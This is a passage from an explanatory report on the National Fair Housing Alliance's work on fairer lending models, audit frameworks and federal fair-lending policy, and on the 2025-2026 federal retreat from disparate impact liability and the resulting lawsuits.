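Merrill and colleagues acknowledged other limits of the data. They knew almost nothing about the borrowers' finances beyond the credit score and the debt ratio, and the debt ratio was missing for 59 percent of records. About one in 12 HMDA records appeared more than once because of how the two sources were merged. They recommended repeating the study with rejected applications, economic conditions and more facts about applicants. They also left out the 2017 loans so that others could test the method on them, though an outsider would need CoreLogic's permission to use its data.

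The press release for the study, National Fair Housing Alliance's *New Report Outlines Method for Improving Mortgage Fairness* (2024), makes stronger claims than the study supports. It opens by claiming that such techniques "can eliminate bias" in underwriting. In it, Saleh puts the gain in approval rates for Black and Hispanic homebuyers at 5 to 13 percent "with no corresponding increase in risk." The study did not measure whether risk increased. Its accuracy score describes how well a model ranks all borrowers, and two models with the same score can approve groups of people who default at different rates. A lender would want to see the default rate among the newly approved before changing its model.

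### Searching across model families

Distribution matching requires a lender to rebuild its training process, so the Alliance looked for a less demanding method in its next study. The method relies on what computer scientists call model multiplicity, the idea that many models can predict about equally well overall and still give different predictions for individuals. Some of these models will be fairer than others, so a lender can look for a less discriminatory alternative by comparing models it could have chosen anyway.

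Most such searches adjust the settings of one type of model. Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, proposed comparing different types first, which they call a horizontal search. They trained five common types on HMDA data from 2021 to predict whether a lender had approved or denied each application. They coded a denial as the positive result, so a false positive is an applicant whom the model would reject although the real lender said yes. Predictive parity compares how often the model's predicted denials were right for each group. The gaps between White and Black applicants, in percentage points, varied widely:

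| Model | Gap in false positives | Gap in predictive parity |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 10 | 18 |
| Nearest neighbors | 4 | 19 |
| Decision tree | 17 | 14 |
| Naive Bayes | 5 | 18 |
| Random forest | 43 | 3 |

The random forest, which averages many decision trees, was the worst model by one measure and the best by the other. Pooling groups can also mislead. Logistic regression had a 10-point gap in false positives for Black applicants but none for people of color as a whole.

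Samad and colleagues therefore argued that fairness scores alone are not enough to choose a model. They imagined a lender with $1 billion to lend and plotted the expected value of each model's loans against the share of Black applicants it denied. The random forest had the highest expected loan value but denied more Black applicants, while naive Bayes did the least harm but made the worst predictions. The researchers favored a compromise, such as nearest neighbors or a decision tree, and said the choice should depend on the lender's priorities.

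The paper wrongly treats the random forest's 43-point gap in false positive rates as a disadvantage for White applicants, whose rate was lower. If a false positive is a wrongful denial, a lower rate favors them. The gap is then consistent with the model's high denial rate for Black applicants, though the paper presents the two as a contrast.

The test also makes the large assumption that every approved loan was repaid and every denied applicant would have defaulted. "Accuracy" therefore means agreement with past lenders' decisions, including any bias in them. Even the random forest matched those decisions only a little more than 67 percent of the time, and the public data lack credit scores. The exercise shows how a lender might compare models, but not which type to buy.

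Stronger evidence for the underlying idea comes from outside the Alliance. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes training many versions of several types of model, some of them on HMDA mortgage data. Accuracy usually varied by less than 5 percent between the best and worst versions, while disparate impact varied much more, so picking the fairest version sacrificed little accuracy. The main exception was the random forest trained on mortgage data, where the fairest version could lose about 5 percent in accuracy. These experiments used small public datasets, and a bank's own models may behave differently.

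Samad and colleagues also restated the FairPlay results in a footnote, writing that distribution matching had cut borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants by 20 percent. The earlier study instead found a narrower gap between predicted rates, and no borrower paid less because of it.

### Race data and disparate treatment

Samad and colleagues ran their models with and without the applicant's race as an input. Including race generally raised the expected value of the loans and often lowered the denial rate for Black applicants. A lender ordinarily could not use the models that included race, because basing a loan decision on race is disparate treatment.

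Distribution matching keeps race out of the finished model, but it uses each borrower's race during training, and the developers choose the weights to change outcomes by race. A critic could call that disparate treatment at an earlier stage. In the study's national neural network, matching reduced the influence of the credit score from 59 to 52 percent, while the influence of a variable marking loans from the wholesale channel rose from about 1 to 6 percent. If some groups use that channel more than others, the variable may be acting as a stand-in for race, which would support the critic's argument.

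The usual reply is that the finished model treats two applicants with identical files the same, whatever their race. Lenders also need race data to comply with disparate impact law, because nobody can find a disparate impact, or a less discriminatory alternative, without comparing groups. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in its 2024 fair lending report that good testing includes a search for such alternatives.

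This reply works best for a lender that builds several models without race and then uses race data only to compare them. It is weaker for distribution matching, where race data shape the model itself. It also depends on a duty to avoid disparate impact, so the federal retreat from that standard strengthens the objection. The Alliance still treats the matter as open, and says a May 2025 essay from its lab identifies gaps in policy on fairness techniques and the responsible use of protected-class data.

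### Purpose, Process and Monitoring

The Alliance's audit framework starts with whether to build a model at all, a decision already made in both experiments. In *Purpose, Process, and Monitoring*, Akinwumi, Rice and Sharma (2022) drew on federal guidance to banks about model risk, a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and a common industry template for data projects. They thought traditional fair lending reviews focused too narrowly on a model's inputs and outputs.

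The Alliance used the framework to audit an automated valuation model for homes. It reported the audit in one sentence that didn't name the product or give results, so the details of the valuation model in the next three paragraphs are illustrative.

In the Purpose stage, the auditor asks whose interests the system serves, what it optimizes, and how its owner will measure performance and fairness. A valuation model that minimizes its average error across a city can still be badly wrong about homes in a few Black neighborhoods. The auditor would want the owner to report errors by neighborhood and to say whether the estimates are for browsing or for deciding how much a bank will lend. Some systems should fail at this stage because the harm they pose is too great.

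The Process stage covers how the team built the model and has five parts. The auditor looks at the makeup and fair housing training of the staff, then at the data, including which groups and which values are missing. Sales records, for example, might be sparse in some areas or omit renovations. The auditor next reviews the model, any variables that act as proxies for race, and evidence that the developers looked for a less discriminatory alternative. The auditor then compares results on training and test data and examines explanations for some of the highest and lowest predictions, making sure every racial group is in the sample. Finally, the developers must document where people should not use the model, which might include valuing unusual houses.

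Monitoring begins once the model is in use. A model trained before a jump in house prices may make more errors afterward, perhaps more in some neighborhoods than others. The auditor compares current data, predictions and fairness scores with those from development, and the owner uses the differences to decide whether to retrain, patch or retire the model. This stage also includes defenses against attacks, such as attempts to learn whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

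The framework thoroughly covers what auditors should ask, but it sets no threshold for passing, so two auditors could disagree about whether the same gap in valuation errors is acceptable. It also depends on access to code, data and staff, which outside groups rarely get without the owner's consent. Akinwumi and colleagues call it "the gold standard," but they would need published audits to support that label.

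Evidence of the audit framework's use comes almost entirely from the Alliance. The 2022 impact statement says that Ohio's state government was using the framework to check that its own systems were responsible, but doesn't name the systems or give the results. The team was also auditing a model that guesses people's age and gender from images, and it later used the framework to review FairPlay's code. By the end of 2022, people had downloaded the document more than 300 times. In a March 2026 Alliance blog post, the lab introduced a broader framework for weighing an AI system's risks and benefits, including its effects on communities and the environment.

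### The debiasing toolkit and other tools

It is unclear whether the National Fair Housing Alliance released the debiasing toolkit it had promised for 2023. In February of that year, it still planned to assess FairPlay's algorithms for inclusion in the toolkit. Its lab's list of applications now includes FairLensKit, an interactive tool that resembles the original plan. Students, data scientists and policy staff can use it to try fairness techniques and see the effect on accuracy. The list gives no release date and does not mention the earlier toolkit, so FairLensKit may be the same project under a new name or a separate one.

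The rental-aid website Frontdoor became available to the public in March 2022. The National Fair Housing Alliance designed it to connect tenants with emergency assistance in under 10 minutes.

The lab has also begun to test language models. At a 2025 conference in Pittsburgh, it presented a poster on bias in property descriptions written by seven open and closed models. A description can discourage buyers by hinting at who belongs in a neighborhood, even without mentioning race. The National Fair Housing Alliance calls the results preliminary, and its summary includes neither figures nor the models' names.

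## The work on federal rules, training and hiring

Lenders have little reason to adopt methods such as distribution matching unless regulators expect them to look for fairer models. In December 2021 Akinwumi and Rice proposed what regulators should expect in *An AI Fair Lending Policy Agenda for the Federal Financial Regulators*, which the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published. Their co-authors included FairPlay's founders, Kareem Saleh and John Merrill, whose company stood to gain customers if regulators demanded more testing. The Alliance's *Research* page lists the main requests:

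- set clear expectations for how lenders test for discrimination
- clarify how lenders should search for less discriminatory alternatives
- broaden the guidance on model risk, which tells banks how to check that their models work, to cover discrimination
- issue guidance on models that lenders buy from outside companies
- improve public data and research

Regulators partly met the first two requests and then reversed course. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said in 2024 that good testing includes a search for alternatives, but in 2026 it removed the legal duty behind that search. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which supervises Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, had issued fair lending guidance and required regular reports from the two companies. It has since withdrawn the guidance and the reporting requirement, and in February 2026 it repealed its fair lending regulation,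 as the Alliance told Maxine Waters in *Request for Information on AI Risks and Modernization in Financial Services* (2026). The Government Accountability Office recommended in September 2025 that the FHFA tell the two companies in writing how to comply with fair lending requirements. The FHFA neither agreed nor disagreed, and the recommendation was still open in August 2026.

The requests on model risk and outside vendors appear to be unmet. In its letter to Waters, the Alliance still urged Congress and regulators to adopt its audit framework and hold vendors accountable for discriminatory systems.

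The housing and justice departments refused to share their discrimination complaint data for the Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report*, the first refusal since the series began in 1996. Complaint records help show where people are reporting discrimination, though nobody could use them to retrain a lending model.

### Contributions and claims of influence

The Alliance took a primary role in writing a July 2021 comment letter to federal regulators on AI in finance, which 44 organizations signed. In its 2022 impact statement, the Alliance said that more than 300 federal, state and local agencies had used the letter to write policies. It did not name any of them, and elsewhere in the statement it called them "organizations."

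The letter's signers argued that lenders using complex models must still give rejected applicants accurate reasons. One later federal document did address that duty, a CFPB circular issued in June 2022 and withdrawn in May 2025. The letter may have influenced the circular, but lending rules already required accurate reasons, so the bureau could have reached the same view without it.

The Alliance had a limited part in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of nonbinding principles that the White House science office published in 2022. It answered the office's request for information on biometric technologies, such as face recognition, and that request was one of several sources for the principles.

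The impact statement lists two responses to the AI risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but both links lead to September 2021 comments on a separate NIST paper about identifying and managing bias. The Alliance may have influenced the framework indirectly. In 2024 it joined NIST's AI safety consortium, which had more than 200 members. Membership gave it a way to be heard, but there is no sign that the Alliance changed any of the consortium's decisions. That year it also entered a NIST contest to detect AI-generated text. Its team could often tell human from machine writing but had more trouble identifying which company's model had produced a text.

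The Alliance's largest claim is that, by the end of 2022, the government had implemented 66 percent of the "administrative policy recommendations" in a February 2021 roadmap for the Biden administration and Congress. That figure excludes anything that needed a vote in Congress. It also covers housing and lending in general, and the Alliance did not say which recommendations it counted or how many concerned AI. The new administration probably already wanted to carry out some of the recommendations, and officials could have done those without reading the roadmap.

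### Who took part

By the end of 2022 the initiative had held nine training sessions and workshops for more than 2,700 people. The sessions averaged about 300 people each, so they were more likely lectures or webinars than hands-on practice with models. The Alliance reported attendance but not what people learned or whether any of them later changed a system at work.

The initiative's team was more diverse than the tech industry. The Alliance said that 43 percent of the team were women and 71 percent were people of color, while Black workers made up 7 percent of the tech workforce and Latino workers 8 percent. The team's percentages are consistent with a group of seven, in which one new hire would move each figure by several points. The initiative's three interns were all young people of color. Three team members attended academic programs at Oxford and at KU Leuven in Belgium.

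One of the four largest US banks had "expressed an interest" in working with the Alliance to diversify the bank's modeling team, but the Alliance did not report an outcome. A coalition called GATES (Group Acting for Tech Equity Systems) was to launch in 2023 with engineers, researchers, civil rights groups and housing companies. It was to help the Alliance produce at least three publications a year. The Alliance lists one research paper for 2023 and three for 2024, and its summaries do not mention GATES.

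The 2023 hackathon drew 30 participants, and the winning team worked on home valuation. The contest let newcomers work on a real housing problem, but one weekend can't show whether they stayed in the field. The Alliance also scheduled a Responsible AI Symposium for 2026.

The best evidence of a change in who works in technology is therefore that all three interns got jobs at the Alliance itself. Showing a wider effect would require following trainees and contestants for several years and comparing their careers with those of similar people who did not take part.

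### Do diverse teams build fairer models?

The National Fair Housing Alliance also values diversity as a way to improve software, writing that a diverse and inclusive team "will lead to responsible solutions that benefit consumers." Its audit framework therefore has auditors look at the age, gender, race and education of the people who build and run a system.

For support, the Alliance cited its own experience and a 2015 article by Adam Galinsky and colleagues, *Maximizing the Gains and Minimizing the Pains of Diversity*. It used the article for the point that diversity can prompt more critical analysis and deeper processing of information. That could plausibly help in lending, as Rice had argued in 2021. But "can prompt" is much weaker than "will lead to," and the article's title mentions the pains of diversity as well as the gains. The Alliance cited no comparison of models built by different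 teams. A direct test would be to give equally skilled teams of different composition the same loan data and the same amount of time, then compare the accuracy of their models and the gaps between groups.

The initiative's experiments show that a model's fairness can change a great deal while the team stays the same. Oversight probably matters too. In its letter to Waters, the Alliance cited a 2026 study of lenders' fairness programs by Emily Black and colleagues, who found that much of the effective work depended on federal supervision. The claim that diverse hiring produces fairer models remains a hypothesis, though such hiring is worthwhile regardless as a matter of equal opportunity.

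### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The government began withdrawing that supervision after President Trump issued an executive order against disparate impact liability in April 2025. In September, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which enforces the Fair Housing Act, told staff to prioritize cases with clear evidence of intentional discrimination. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a legal blog, reports that HUD called earlier enforcement "ideological" and suggested that it had made housing more expensive and less fair.

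In January 2026, HUD proposed deleting its disparate impact rules entirely. It had adopted them in 2013 and tried to narrow them in 2020, but a court blocked the narrower version, and HUD restored the original test in 2023, according to Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*.

HUD gave two main reasons for the proposal. It said interpretation should be left to "courts, not a Federal agency," in a passage quoted by NCSHA, the association of state housing finance agencies. It also said, in a summary reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Rule* (2026), that the rules presumed unlawful discrimination whenever outcomes varied between groups.

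HUD's second reason misdescribes the test, because a defendant can justify a policy that produces a gap. The Supreme Court also held in 2015 that a plaintiff must show a strong causal link between the policy and the harm. HUD's first reason is better, because the same ruling confirmed that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, so judges could keep hearing them without a HUD rule. But this also limits what HUD can achieve by deleting the rule. Landlords and lenders would still be liable under the statute, but they would no longer have the agency's account of how the test works.

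The CFPB went further in April 2026, declaring that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not support disparate impact claims and removing the "effects test" from its regulation, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026). The bureau reasoned that the act lacks the language about effects that Congress used in other statutes. Opponents had argued in *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) that the phrase "on the basis of" is enough to allow the claims. The 2015 ruling does not settle this dispute, because it concerned a different law.

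The CFPB also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, which the Alliance fears will let lenders aim their online marketing at White neighborhoods. And it restricted special purpose credit programs, through which lenders serve groups that have had trouble getting loans. The same month, HUD withdrew its guidance on digital housing ads, which were the subject of the Alliance's case against Facebook.

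Mortgage borrowers can still bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act despite the CFPB's change. The change matters more for credit cards, car loans and most business loans, which the act generally does not cover.

### Lawsuits and current status

The Alliance sued the CFPB in federal court in Washington on May 27, 2026. Its co-plaintiffs are Rise Economy, a community investment group, and two companies that test lending models for bias, BLDS and SolasAI. The companies' business depends partly on the legal duty that the CFPB removed. In *National Fair Housing Alliance Sues CFPB and Acting Director Vought*, the Alliance said that the rule contradicts the statute. "The statute did not change," Rice said. The Alliance also said that the bureau had rushed the rule, with a 30-day comment period over Thanksgiving and no review panel for small businesses. It also disputes Russell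 Vought's authority to lead the bureau.

The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, as the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor pointed out. Lenders can therefore rely on the new rule for now. The plaintiffs amended their complaint in August, according to the Alliance's *Blog & Resources* page. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers have since brought a second challenge, which Rouzer (2026) describes in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

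States had less success against HUD. Sixteen states sued over its September 2025 enforcement guidance, according to American Banker's *Democratic AGs sue HUD over fair housing guidance*. The states agreed to drop what appears to be the same case, according to Law360's *States Drop Suit Over HUD's Fair Housing Funding Changes*. Husch Blackwell, a law firm, has tracked the other federal changes, including those under Title VI, the civil rights law for programs that receive federal money.

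| Rule or case | Status in early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| CFPB lending rule | In force since July 21, 2026 | Consumer Finance Monitor |
| The Alliance's suit against the CFPB | Pending, with briefs due into January 2027 | Consumer Finance Monitor |
| National Urban League's suit against the CFPB | Pending since October 29, 2026 | Rouzer |
| HUD's Fair Housing Act proposal | Not final | Husch Blackwell |
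| HUD's Title VI proposal | Not final; comments closed October 9, 2026 | Husch Blackwell |
| Justice Department's Title VI rule | Final since December 2025 | Husch Blackwell |
| States' suit against HUD | Dropped | Law360 |

### The lab's count of public comments

The Responsible AI Lab used language models to measure opposition to both rules. *At-Risk Communities & the Proposed HUD Rule* (Mugge-Durum, Lam and Akinwumi, 2026) used four models to classify 592 of the 1,109 comments on the HUD proposal. Those 592 were all that HUD had posted by late February. Each model estimated the probability that a comment belonged in each of five categories, such as substantive opposition or support. The researchers assigned a category if its probability passed that model's cutoff, which ranged from 50 to 66 percent. All four models classified most of the comments as opposed.

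That result is believable, but the researchers did not report checking the labels against human readers. They also treated the comments as evidence that "the American public is largely opposed," although people who write to HUD about a technical rule are not a representative sample of the public. The Alliance had organized some of the opposition, leading a coalition described in *174 National, State, and Local Organizations Demand HUD Preserves Key Rule* (2026). An agency must respond to significant arguments in the comments but does not have to follow the majority.

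In its announcement of the lawsuit, the Alliance said that the lab had evaluated more than 64,500 comments on the CFPB rule and that 96 percent of the unique ones opposed ending disparate impact. But *The People of America Said No* (Lam, Mugge-Durum and Akinwumi, 2026) describes an analysis of 702 substantive letters, about 1 percent of that total. The 96 percent figure probably refers to those letters. Many of the other comments may have been copies of form letters, which it would have been reasonable to set aside.

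### States and private enforcement

Civil rights protections in housing and lending now depend more on state law. In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general said in guidance that they would keep enforcing these protections (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). Illinois and New Jersey have preserved or strengthened disparate impact liability, while a similar effort in Delaware stalled, according to the *September White Paper* (2026) from AFSA, a lenders' trade group.

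The Alliance had begun studying state policy before the retreat. With the University of Michigan, it surveyed 480 AI bills from the 2024 state legislative sessions and found growing interest in regulating software that sets rents. It has since held a webinar called "Where States Lead."

Private groups can still sue or file complaints. In July 2026 the Alliance and two Pennsylvania groups settled with Tenant Turner, a rental software company they had accused of restricting access for people with housing vouchers. The company agreed to correct the policies. Such cases depend on local groups that can investigate. The Alliance says federal attempts to cut these groups' funding forced some to close temporarily and most to reduce services. Its *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* says the groups and the Justice Department handled 20,805 complaints in 2025, down from 24,001 in 2024. The drop does not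 show that discrimination fell, because there were fewer staff to take complaints.

### Industry's case for lighter or uniform rules

A lender has practical reasons to want less disparate impact liability. Its model may predict defaults well and still produce gaps between groups that stem from differences in wages or family wealth. To defend the model, the lender has to pay experts to show that no fairer version would have worked, and there is always another version to try. Husch Blackwell expects the federal changes to reduce regulatory risk for consumer lenders and fintech companies. Lower risk could encourage some of them to try new models that reach more borrowers.

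Lighter rules could also change how lenders test. Saleh described a fear that searching for alternatives would produce evidence against the lender. Removing the liability reduces that fear, but it also removes a major reason to search. Opponents of the CFPB rule wrote in *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* that the bureau had given no concrete example of the harm it wanted to prevent.

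Industry was divided over the rollback. The National Association of Realtors opposed HUD's proposal, arguing that disparate impact is settled law and helps protect property rights against discriminatory local policies (NAR 2026). The National Housing Conference warned that the CFPB's changes would confuse lenders because the old federal rule matched the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* describes the result as a "compliance minefield," with California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keeping strict rules. A national lender may still have to test to the strictest state's standard, so it could lose the convenience of one rule without saving much on compliance.

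The Trump administration has responded by trying to limit the states as well. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, proposed a policy under which federal law would override state requirements to reduce bias in AI. The commission argues that suppressing a model's accurate results is a form of deception. In August it also stopped pursuing disparate impact cases under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Alliance replied that state fair lending laws have coexisted with the FTC's powers for decades. It also pointed to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when federal bank regulators often blocked states from policing lenders.

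The FTC's theory assumes that reducing bias makes a model less accurate. Preliminary results from the FairPlay study are some evidence against that.
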